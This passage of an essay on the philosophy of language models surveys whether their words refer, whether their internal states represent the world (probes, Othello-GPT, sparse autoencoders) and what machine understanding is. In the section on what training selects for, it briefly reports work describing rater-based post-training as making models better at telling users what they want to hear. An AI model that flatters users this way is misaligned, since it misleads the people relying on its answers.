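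This explains why the text seems meaningful, but not why the pretence works so well. Sita learns something true about mammals by pretending that somebody wrote the chatbot's answer, and would do so again tomorrow, but she learns nothing about any window by pretending that somebody wrote the ant's trail. The obvious difference is that the chatbot's answer depends, through training, on what people have written about bats. Several philosophers think this kind of dependence is enough to give the words meaning.

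### Names and their histories

Most of them start from Saul Kripke's account of names. Somebody names a baby, and other people learn the name from the parents and pass it on. A speaker who learns the name much later refers to that person because of this chain, not because of anything she knows. Wheeler mentions someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. The belief is false, but it is still about Einstein. A person who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and concludes that Botticelli is a kind of pasta can still refer to the painter. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, calls this a form of externalism, because what determines the reference is outside the speaker's mind.

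Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply to language models the view that what a name refers to depends on its history of use. In their example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved it, but Luke can now use the name to say false things about Peano, simply because he got it from people who use it for Peano. A model's training text contains the name with the same history, so Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason why a model would need any further contact with Peano to refer to him. They ask only whether a model's words relate to the world, a narrower question than Bender and Koller's, which was whether a model can learn how words relate to the world.

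Kripke added, however, that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Gary Ostertag raises this as a challenge to the externalist approach, because it is unclear whether models can form such an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, perhaps just an intention to be part of a linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that models can or can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that being part of the community of English speakers doesn't settle which sense of "bat" a speaker intends.

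Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), thinks a model's design can replace the intention to use a name as it was used before, because developers build models to go on using words as the training text uses them. Wheeler objects that training doesn't process the text as sentences. He compares it to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which doesn't depend on what Kant was saying. The comparison is unfair because models can answer questions about Kant, and the count would be useless for that. A photocopier doesn't process a page as sentences either, yet the copy means what the page means. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's account of how it works, but ChatGPT's own output stated that this account came from public documents and not from looking inside.

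Wheeler thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false because its designers meant it to produce true ones. He gives the example of a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F". That sentence is true or false even though the thermostat intends nothing.

Pepp, in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), drops Kripke's condition altogether. According to Millière and Buckner, she argues from cases of involuntary reference and children's use of language that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. A man who says "Margaret" in his sleep may be an example. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that his concept of Margaret probably produced the word, which is all they require. Emma Borg takes a position close to Pepp's. She holds that a model's words have their standing meaning in English through deference to the community of English speakers,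 but denies that models have original intentionality.

All of these accounts need a way to choose between chains when several people share a name. In *Making AI Intelligible*, a name refers to the main causal source of the information that a system has stored with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if Muhammad Ali is the main source for "Muhammad", a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to relying only on the main source in the training data. But the bank's messages reach the right Samuel because its computer has linked each message to an account, and a chatbot may have the customer's file in its prompt. Eliot Michaelson has argued that what happens after someone utters a word can also determine its reference, so if a model writes "bat" and its next sentence is about hanging upside down in caves, that would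 count in favour of the animal.

Sometimes nothing in the text settles which kind of bat is meant. The same can happen when people speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that if Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she has reported whatever the speaker said. The speaker's intention determines what "bat" means in her report, and her own intention only defers to it.

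### Borrowing from people who know the thing

Another philosopher of language, Gareth Evans, divided the users of a name into two groups. Producers deal with the named person or thing directly and can add to what the community knows about it. Consumers only pick up information that others pass on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can still use it to refer to him.

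Language models fit Evans's description of consumers. Researchers have tested whether models can recognise, for example, that in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", Barbara is a person, the UK is a place and the NHS is an organisation. Models did well even without special training for the task, which suggests that they had stored some of the information that goes with such names. Evans required speakers to show that they intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to deal with names that several people share. Anyone who applies his account to models has to drop that requirement or replace it. But the account still captures part of Bender and Koller's point. There would be no naming practices to join if everyone were a consumer, so models depend on people for these practices in a way that people as a whole don't depend on models.

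### Photocopiers, libraries and new sentences

A model can copy names directly from its training text, but most of its sentences are not copied. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that a model is nevertheless a device for passing on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. They credit the idea to the psychologist Alison Gopnik and call their version bibliotechnism. It holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning in their text must come from text that people wrote.

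Lederman and Mahowald build up to language models from simpler machines. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" keeps its meaning in the copies. The next machine is a program that prints single words picked at random from a collection of texts. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, because the program copied the word from somebody who was referring to him. But if the words happen to come out as "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of writing. Another program replaces the name in an existing sentence with a different one. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which nobody has written before. That sentence is false, so it must mean something. It has meaning, unlike the randomly assembled sentence,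 because this program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

A grammatical string of words can be nonsense, so grammar generally isn't enough to give text meaning. Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that models preserve intelligibility, where a text is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. As evidence, they note that models nearly always produce intelligible text, and that a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

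Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a language they call English*, which has the same syntax as English but completely different meanings. If its speakers wrote text with exactly the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would have the same weights and outputs. They conclude that a model responds to statistics and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same copy of a page whether it was in English or English*, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. They say this is because a photocopier barely changes the text, whereas copying out a book carelessly enough can lose its meaning. A model changes the text a great deal, so what matters is whether those changes preserve the meaning. People learn true things about bats from a model's answers, which suggests that the changes often do preserve it.

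### A name for the left ear

Lederman and Mahowald also raise a difficulty for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and give true facts about that person under an unrelated, made-up name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If nobody in the training text used that name for him, the model can't have inherited the reference from that text.

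The problem is sharper when the model has made the thing it names. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a cat made of keyboard characters, with names for its parts. The model draws one, calls the left ear Brim and the right ear Tuck, and adds, "Brim is one character taller than Tuck." Anyone can check this against the drawing, so it seems to be true or false. But no one could have written about either ear before the model drew it.

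Lederman and Mahowald look for people whose intentions might give "Brim" its reference. The raters who score a model's answers in post-training can't be the source, because a base model could probably name parts of a drawing too. The developers can't be the source either. One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are and another might build the same model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything. The user could intend "Brim" to refer to whatever the model picks, but the model would write the same thing if a random process had produced the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising option, but it would make too many things count as meaningful. If frogs evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the croak wouldn't be a word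 of English.

Lederman and Mahowald's own solution is to consider giving up the claim that models have no attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions. Roughly following Dennett's intentional stance, if a system has attitudes whenever attributing them explains its behavior well, models may qualify. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history will say that Lu teaches students and reads French. If it then invents a job at Harvard for Lu, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. The simplest explanation is that it believes these things. So it may also intend "Brim" to refer to the left ear, in which case the name gets its reference in the usual way. Lederman and Mahowald present this as some evidence that models have attitudes, not as proof, and they have some sympathy with the alternative view that "Brim" doesn't refer.

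Pepp's solution, as Millière and Buckner describe it, requires less than an intention. She suggests that the ability to have a particular object in mind is more basic and comes before language, and that a model might achieve this by processing its input and its own output. For Lederman and Mahowald, the evidence is the model's behavior, such as whether it distinguishes Brim from Tuck and stops mentioning Brim once the user has deleted the left ear. On Pepp's account, it would also be natural to look inside the model for a state that tracks that ear. If only a name needs explaining, her account fits the case better, since it doesn't require the model to have a whole set of beliefs and desires. But having an object in mind is itself a case of aboutness, so she has to explain what it consists of in a model.

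New names alone don't prove much. A word processor will call a new document "Untitled 3" and display a warning that Untitled 3 has unsaved changes, but nobody thinks the program has beliefs. Its programmers arranged for the name to refer to the new document. Lederman and Mahowald accept something similar for thermometers, and they reject it for models only because of their judgment about the two teams. That judgment is not obvious to critics of machine minds, who could say that a model's text means more when somebody has built the model to answer questions. The drawing is harder to reconcile with the comparison between models and consumers of names, because the model drew the ear and produced the first statement about it, as Evans expected of producers.

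### Words that don't refer to anything

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that reference is not the main source of meaning, using examples such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine". The second phrase is meaningful even though no such machine has ever existed to start a causal chain between it and the phrase. They favour conceptual-role semantics, on which a concept gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts, above all the inferences it takes part in. Someone who understands "perpetual motion machine" knows that it would run for ever without fuel and that physics rules it out. Text is full of evidence about such connections, so a model could learn them from text alone.

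The view works best for logical words. Anyone who uses "and" correctly will infer "It's cold and it's raining" from "It's cold" and "It's raining", and will infer either part from the combined sentence. If following these rules is what it takes to mean *and*, a model that follows them also means *and*.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern doesn't determine what it is a pattern of. For example, an AND-gate is an electrical component that outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. That matches the way the truth of "A and B" depends on the truth of A and B, but the 1s may just be high voltages. The pattern is that of the word "and" only if A and B are already claims that can be true or false, and on their view a model never produces such claims. The objection applies to a larger network too, since adding connections between symbols doesn't by itself connect any of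 them to the world. Millière and Buckner also worry that correlations between tokens may only imitate the inferences that are supposed to give concepts their meaning.

This is a serious objection to the view that conceptual roles explain all meaning, but it has much less force if some words already get their meaning from elsewhere. If "It's cold" inherits its meaning from people who were talking about the weather, the rules for "and" can apply to a claim that already has meaning. Histories of use and conceptual roles therefore seem complementary, with the first better suited to explaining "Peano" and the second to explaining "and".

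### Meaningful words and meaning them

The case that a model's outputs have meaning is fairly good, at least for ordinary sentences made of words already in use. The main objection is that every meaningful use of words requires a fresh intention, but this is hard to accept in full because photocopies and automatic bank messages seem to have meaning without one. Very little follows about the model itself, however. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish what a word refers to from what an agent refers to by using it, and their defence of bibliotechnism concerns only the words. If a photocopier prints a letter that says "I'm sorry I missed your birthday", the copy contains an apology, but the photocopier isn't sorry and hasn't apologised.

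A model's answer could mean that bats can fly without the model itself meaning that. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, for the model to mean it, something inside the model would have to stand for bats and lead it to choose the word "bats".

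## Whether a model's internal states represent the world

To find out whether anything inside a model stands for bats, we first need a standard for when an internal state stands for something. Engineers tend to be generous about this. As Millière and Buckner point out, they often use "representation" for any pattern of activations that goes along with some feature of the input. Philosophers of cognitive science usually ask for three things:

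1. Information. The state varies reliably with the thing it represents.
2. Use. The system relies on the state for that information, so changing the state would change the system's behavior in a way that fits.
3. Error. The state can be wrong.

A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree uses them, so they don't represent its age for the tree. A frog does use the nerve cells that fire when a fly goes past, because their firing makes it snap at the fly. It is harder to explain how those cells could misrepresent what is there.

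### The frog and the bee

Sometimes a bee sets off the same cells, and the frog snaps at it. This looks like a mistake, but if the cells stand for whatever reliably makes them fire, they stand for flies or bees, and the frog was right. We could add anything else that fools the frog to the list, so the frog would never be wrong. The way the frog uses the cells doesn't help either, because it snaps at flies and bees alike. The drink machine in Panama raised the same difficulty with quarters and slugs, but its owners' purposes could settle what counted as a mistake, whereas the frog has no designer whose purposes could do this.

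Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to detect. Frogs with these cells had more offspring because the cells led them to flies, while the bees only got them stung. The cells' function is therefore to detect flies, and they fail at it when a bee sets them off. On these theories, a state can even fail most of the time and still be about what it was selected to detect. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) mentions prey animals that often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them far less harm than a missed predator.

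The history doesn't always settle exactly what a state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that the philosopher Karen Neander takes similar states in toads to represent small, dark, moving objects. A bee is small, dark and moving, so on her view a toad that snaps at one is unlucky but hasn't misrepresented anything. Toads caught flies by catching small, dark, moving objects, so both descriptions fit the history.

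### Testing for grammatical number

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has turned the three conditions into tests for language models. The tests could be applied, for example, to a model completing "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", not "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Perhaps a pattern of activations in one of the model's layers represents the subject as plural.

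To test whether a layer's activations carry information about grammatical number, researchers run sentences with known singular or plural subjects through the model and record the activations at that layer. They then train a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the activations alone whether the subject was singular or plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry that information.

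That doesn't show that the model uses the information. To find out, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. One team erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers can also switch the number instead of erasing it. After "I ate these", a model should prefer "apples" to "apple". If researchers edit its state for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was probably using that information.

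The test for error starts from a mistake, such as the model writing "The key to the cabinets are". The model may have represented the subject as plural, or it may have represented it correctly as singular and gone wrong at a later step. Researchers can use the probe to find out which happened. If the probe reads "plural", they push the state towards singular and run the model again. If the model now writes "is", the plural state probably caused the wrong verb, and the model had misrepresented the subject. If the probe reads "singular" in the original run, the fault more likely lies in a later step.

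This test assumes that the state has the function of tracking grammatical number, which no probe can establish. The assumption is reasonable for grammar, because a model that loses track of the subject will often predict the wrong verb, and training penalises that error. But a noun's number is a fact about text, so this case doesn't show that a model's states represent things outside text, such as bats and mountains.

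### Stuck in the dictionary

In 1990, Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of shapes you look up leads to more shapes, never to the things they stand for. Unlike Searle, Harnad wasn't asking whether a system understands, and he thought the problem could be solved. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for language models, where the vectors seem to lead only to other vectors.

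Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that adding images or a body to a model isn't enough to ground its internal states, and isn't necessary either. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model trained on these recordings learns to predict the next few seconds, just as a language model predicts the next token. It would link the word "cat" with the sight of cats and the feel of their fur, but it would still have only records of other people's dealings with cats.

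Perhaps the vectors connect to the world because their pattern matches a pattern in the world. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples pairing colour words with the numerical codes screens use for those colours. Even when all the examples were shades of red, it could work out codes for shades of blue, so the relations among its colour words seem to resemble the relations among the colours. But as with the AND-gate, a pattern doesn't determine what it represents, so something else has to make this one represent colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this must include causes and history, as it does for the frog.

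A model's internal states are causally connected to the world, although the connection runs through what people have written. That need not prevent the states from representing the world, since Alex's thought about quarks also depends on other people. It is harder to say whether models have the right history.

### What training selects for

Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that learning to predict the next token could give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. For example, if every web page overstated the elevation of the village of Zermatt by a thousand metres, training a model to predict those pages would reward a state that matched the stated elevation rather than the real one.

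Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that next-token prediction doesn't seem to be enough, but argue that post-training can supply what is missing. People who rank a model's answers usually look for truth, among other things, and whether an answer about Zermatt is true depends on Zermatt. Training on these rankings therefore favours states that help the model give true answers. If the finished model gets the altitude wrong, it has failed at something it is supposed to do, just as the frog's cells fail when they fire at a bee. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think a prompt can create a temporary function of this kind, for example when it pairs colours with codes and the model has to give the next code.

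But raters reward what they think is true. If they all believed that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the rankings would favour that answer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes this kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. So the history may not settle whether a state has the function of tracking the truth or of tracking what raters will accept, much as it didn't settle whether the toad detects flies or small, dark, moving objects. Training on results that a program can check avoids part of this problem, because whether code runs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. However, a program can check the altitude of Zermatt only by relying on somebody's measurements.

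Goldstein and Levinstein think that even training on next-token prediction may be enough for a model's internal states to represent the world, because representing the world could help the model predict text, just as detecting flies helped frogs leave offspring. They don't think it matters much that mutations are random while training adjusts weights to reduce error.

They also cite a supporting experiment, in which researchers generated sequences of symbols from a hidden process and trained networks of the same type as language models to predict them. The networks were trained only on the process's output, but their activations came to encode how likely the process was to be in each of its hidden states, in the arrangement that mathematical theory predicted for an ideal observer.

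This makes Butlin's doubt less convincing for facts that many people have recorded independently. Web pages about Zermatt contain various mistakes but mostly agree on its real altitude, so a state that tracks the altitude will help to predict the text of many of them. The doubt is still reasonable where nearly everyone agrees on something false. That could not happen in the experiment, because the symbols always came from the process itself and not from people who might be mistaken about it.

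### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment on such representations used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Telling whether a move is legal therefore requires working out what is on the board.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists didn't include the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves nearly all the time, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. It did equally well when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and excluded every game that began with it from the training data.

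The researchers then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. But as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a powerful enough probe might have extracted the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from it. So the researchers also changed the activations to "flip" a disc from one colour to the other. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. The activations therefore carried information about each square that the model used.

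A list of legal Othello moves can't misdescribe the board, so the worry about Zermatt doesn't arise. That also makes Othello an unusually easy case. Goldstein and Levinstein compare its rules to a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others, and they doubt that success at the game is enough to show that a model can represent physical processes.

In 2024 other researchers studied how Othello-GPT gets from the board to its moves. The model seemed to combine a very large number of local rules, some of which conflicted, and the researchers found no compact method like one a person would learn from the rulebook. One of the local rules might be that black can play in a corner if the next two squares in a line are white, then black. Another team found that models trained on navigation and logic puzzles could do well on existing tests even when their internal representation of the problem was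 not very coherent.

This counts against the idea that Othello-GPT grasped the game as a whole. The model may still have represented the board, since the local rules depend on what is on the squares. Similarly, someone who navigates a city by hundreds of separate landmarks represents the city, although she may get lost when a street is closed. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to try out moves in advance, which many cognitive scientists would expect of a full model of the world.

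### Evidence from larger models

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In work published in 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar representations in Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text. Their probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the models' activations. The representations had the same form for cities and landmarks, and they remained stable when the wording of the prompt changed. A probe alone shows only that the activations contain the information. For the agent that collects boiling points in the Alps, we would also want to know whether changing its internal representation of Zermatt changed its answer.

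In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the steps from prompt to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use, rather than testing one internal state at a time. They found that the model could combine separately stored facts, for example to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Many of the same internal features also became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, while separate parts of the network put the answer into the right language. Such a feature can't be tied to one particular word, but it could still reflect similarities in how people use a word and its translations, so the result doesn't fully answer Harnad.

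Researchers have also studied activations without deciding in advance what to look for, using a program called a sparse autoencoder. It breaks activations into many separate features, which people then try to identify. In 2024, researchers used this method to find thousands of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for particular people and things and for errors in computer code. Some features responded to images as well as text, and researchers could change the model's behavior by turning features up or down.

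In a newer method, Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2026) train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Goldstein and Levinstein think both this method and autoencoders reduce the worry about clever probes. That seems right for autoencoders, especially where turning a feature up has the expected effect. It is less clear for a language model that reads activations, since its answers might come from its own training rather than from the activations.

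Together, these results make a good case that models represent some features of the world, at least on theories that explain representation by information, use and history. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but they think language models meet them to a much higher degree.

### From representing to believing

A system can have a state that represents Zermatt's altitude without believing that Zermatt is about 1,600 metres up. Similarly, cells in a person's visual system can represent the edge of a table even if she has no beliefs about edges. A belief has to guide what its owner does in a fairly stable way, together with the owner's other beliefs and desires.

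Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident that models have beliefs, mainly because small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's answer. They suggest two possible replies. The first is that each conversation may have its own believer, so differences between conversations don't matter. This fits well with the view that "it" refers to the virtual instance, but it doesn't help when the answers change within one conversation. The second is that the model's beliefs may stay the same while it says things it doesn't believe. That could be true, but we could find out only by examining its internal states.

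Another doubt comes from the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that people don't believe something unless they can give it up given strong evidence against it. A model's weights stay the same after training, which might suggest that it can't give anything up. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its activations still respond to the prompt. If a user explains that a mountain hut keeps its air at sea-level pressure, the model can take this into account for the rest of the conversation. It won't remember this in the next conversation, but people also forget things.

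Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief:

1. Accuracy. On settled questions that the model has had every chance to learn about, the states that we read as "true" should mostly go with truths.
2. Coherence. If the model has "Paris is in France" down as true, it should have "Paris is not in France" down as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference.
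3. Uniformity. The same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and everything else.
4. Use. The model should rely on the state when it works out what to write.

All four requirements come in degrees, since people aren't perfectly accurate or coherent either. Accuracy is required, even though plenty of beliefs are false, because a model's beliefs can explain its success only if many of them are true.

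### Probes for truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and the probes did very well. But they used only affirmative sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France" or "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, where guessing would get about 50. The probes still failed after some training on other negated sentences.

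So the probes had learned to detect something that usually went with truth in short positive sentences, rather than truth itself. Researchers can easily mistake such a property for truth because they can only use sentences whose truth is beyond dispute. Those sentences also tend to be easy to check online, and most people in the West believe them. A probe that detected any of these properties would get the same score as one that detected truth.

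Another team, led by Collin Burns, tried to avoid using a list of true sentences by looking for a state that behaved consistently across a sentence and its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein report that this method was also fragile. A state that tracks what most people in the West believe passes the same test as one that tracks truth, because if most people in the West believe that Paris is in France, they don't also believe that it isn't.

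Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then looked for states that would work for negations and other combinations of sentences. They used probes to search for a direction in activation space that separates true sentences from false ones. In some cases they found different directions for positive and negated sentences about cities. One explanation they considered was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without having a single state for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this finding as weak evidence against uniformity.

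A system may not need uniformity to have beliefs, though. Herrmann and Levinstein require it largely because we can't read a model's beliefs on new subjects if we have to look in a different place each time. They accept that a model without uniformity could still have beliefs in some sense. Grzankowski and colleagues make the related point that we say animals have beliefs without supposing that these work exactly as ours do. A lack of uniformity is therefore a better reason to distrust a probe than to deny that a model believes anything.

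We learn more about the model itself from the condition of use. Marks and Tegmark tested it by asking a model whether a sentence was true or false while pushing its activations from "true" towards "false", or the reverse, to see whether its answer would change. But a belief should affect much more than how a model labels sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If it believes that umbrellas keep people dry, it should choose the umbrella. If researchers then push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should choose the newspaper. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein said there were no comprehensive tests of this kind across different subjects, because nobody understood well enough how a model combines what it represents to produce an answer.

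It is even harder to measure how strongly a model believes something. Millière and Buckner describe work by Keeling and Street on the three usual methods. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, but its reply is partly random. They can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on a setting that controls how random the output is. They can also use the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, but these are probabilities of words. If a model gives "Water" a 45 percent chance of being the first word of its answer, that doesn't mean it is 45 percent confident in any claim about water.

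## What understanding is, and how much of it models show

A model could represent the altitude of Zermatt, and even believe that the village is about 1,600 metres up, without understanding why water boils there at about 95 degrees Celsius. Understanding seems to take more than having the right facts, and how much more depends on what there is to understand.

Suppose a sign in a mountain hut reads, "Water boils at a lower temperature here because the air pressure is low." A hiker understands the sentence if she knows that it attributes the low boiling point to low air pressure. She may still not know what air has to do with boiling, in which case she doesn't understand why the water boils at a lower temperature. The hut's cook understands why, because he knows how vapour pressure affects boiling. But he might be unable to explain why sweating cools people or why a refrigerator warms the kitchen.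 Someone who understood thermodynamics as a subject could explain all of this and how it fits together.

### Seeing how things hang together

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) reports that many philosophers start from the idea that to understand is "to see how things hang together". They disagree about what such seeing involves.

On one family of accounts, understanding is knowing what depends on what. Someone who understands boiling, for example, knows that water's boiling point depends on the pressure and the pressure depends on the altitude, while the colour of the kettle affects neither. Philosophers usually think knowledge requires belief, and it is disputed whether models have beliefs, so Chen and colleagues suggest that other kinds of representation could take the place of belief in a machine. Evidence of understanding would then be separate internal states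 for altitude, pressure and boiling point, connected in the right direction. Changing the state for pressure should change the boiling point that the model gives, but not the altitude.

James Woodward explains the metaphor of seeing as the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, such as if the hut kept its air at sea-level pressure or the cook used a pressure cooker. On this account, good answers to such questions are the evidence of understanding. Researchers can get this evidence without looking inside the model, but they need questions that the training text hasn't already answered.

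Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as compression. Suppose one student memorises the boiling point of water at two hundred ski resorts, and another remembers only that it falls by about one degree for every 300 metres of altitude. The second student stores far less and can also work out the boiling point at a new resort from its altitude. On this view, the sign of understanding in a model would be that it comes to store less while getting more new cases right.

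Compression alone does not seem to be enough for understanding why, because the student who knows the 300-metre rule may still be baffled by a pressure cooker. A defender of the compression account can reply that a rule about pressure is a better compression because it also covers the cooker. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that a good compression has to capture what depends on what, so the two accounts are less independent than they first appear.

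### A table and an equation

Chen and colleagues leave the choice between the accounts open and propose that anyone who asks whether a machine understands should specify a system, a target and a sense of "understands". The system might be GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with a person guiding it through a problem step by step, or the person and GPT-4 as a unit. The target might be English grammar, a logic puzzle or a patient.

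The main example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of real measurements. EQUATION uses Newton's laws to calculate the distance as half the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by the square of the time, which gives about 44 metres for three seconds. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 percent, because the measurements include the effect of air resistance and the formula ignores it. One scientist concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Another says EQUATION does, because it contains the relation between time and distance that the table only reflects.

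The scientists agree about the programs but disagree about what understanding is. On what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, and a test score is only indirect evidence of that. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do. But an ability is more than a score on one test. If the table has entries for two seconds and three seconds but nothing in between, LOOK-UP can't give the distance an object falls in two and a half seconds, whereas EQUATION gives about 31 metres. So EQUATION can also come out ahead on an ability-based account, if the test includes cases that aren't in the table.

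The example also bears on whether understanding has to be accurate. EQUATION describes a world without air, just as physics textbooks describe planes without friction. Some philosophers conclude that a false picture can provide understanding. Others reply that the true part of the picture provides it, which here would be that distance grows with the square of time. On either view, a model's inaccurate answers don't show that it understands nothing.

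Chen and colleagues add two requirements that people sometimes attach to either account. The first is a history with the thing understood. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient over months of conversation, but talking to a different patient with a similar life would have left it in exactly the same internal state. We might still say that it understands only the patient it has talked to. The second is experience, as when a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is."

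This framework prevents some pointless arguments, but it doesn't settle which sense of "understanding" matters in a given case. A law firm that wants to know whether a model understands contracts probably cares most about how it will handle unusual ones. No finite set of test questions can show for certain how it will handle them, so even someone who thinks understanding is an ability has a reason to look inside the model.

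### Bridges, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the view that understanding is seeing connections. They describe three tiers of understanding, each with a mechanism that researchers have found inside models.

Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal feature that responded to "the colored bridge in SF", mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in other languages, and pictures of it. The feature was most active only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers set its activation to ten times the usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

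State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts in line with the facts. The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco and opened in 1937, but neither fact is part of the concept of the bridge. The small networks that process each position in the text separately seem to store most of these connections. When the feature for the bridge enters such a network, the weights can add features for the city and the year. Experiments that intervened on these networks support this account. Training fixes these connections, but a model can also keep track of facts that change, as Othello-GPT did with the discs on the board.

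Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz look for it in circuits, which are parts of a network that work together on one computation. One common general-purpose circuit finds the previous occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it, so that "Michael" leads to "Jordan" in an article about Michael Jordan. This circuit works equally well on random strings, and Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding.

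The middle tier is the least convincing as a kind of understanding. A quiz champion can know that the bridge opened in 1937 without understanding anything about bridges, and Beckmann and Queloz themselves distinguish understanding from accumulating facts. The middle tier is more convincing when the facts form a system, as the squares of an Othello board do. The top tier comes closest to what philosophers mean by understanding why, and the best evidence for it comes from a small network that learned to add.

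### Fifty-five plus seventy-one

The network is the one Kim used against the Chinese room. It comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda and colleagues trained it to add on a clock face with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 plus 71 makes 13, because the ordinary total is 126 and the count returns to 0 after 112. There are 12,769 such sums. They gave the network the answers to some of these sums, but not the rule.

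The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, like a student who had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on those unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The jump depended on weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights and so favours a compact method over many stored answers.

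The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. A full circle stands for 113, so 55 becomes about 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes about 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn and another 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because going round the circle does that for it. It handles each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them with the formulas taught in school trigonometry, such as:

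cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

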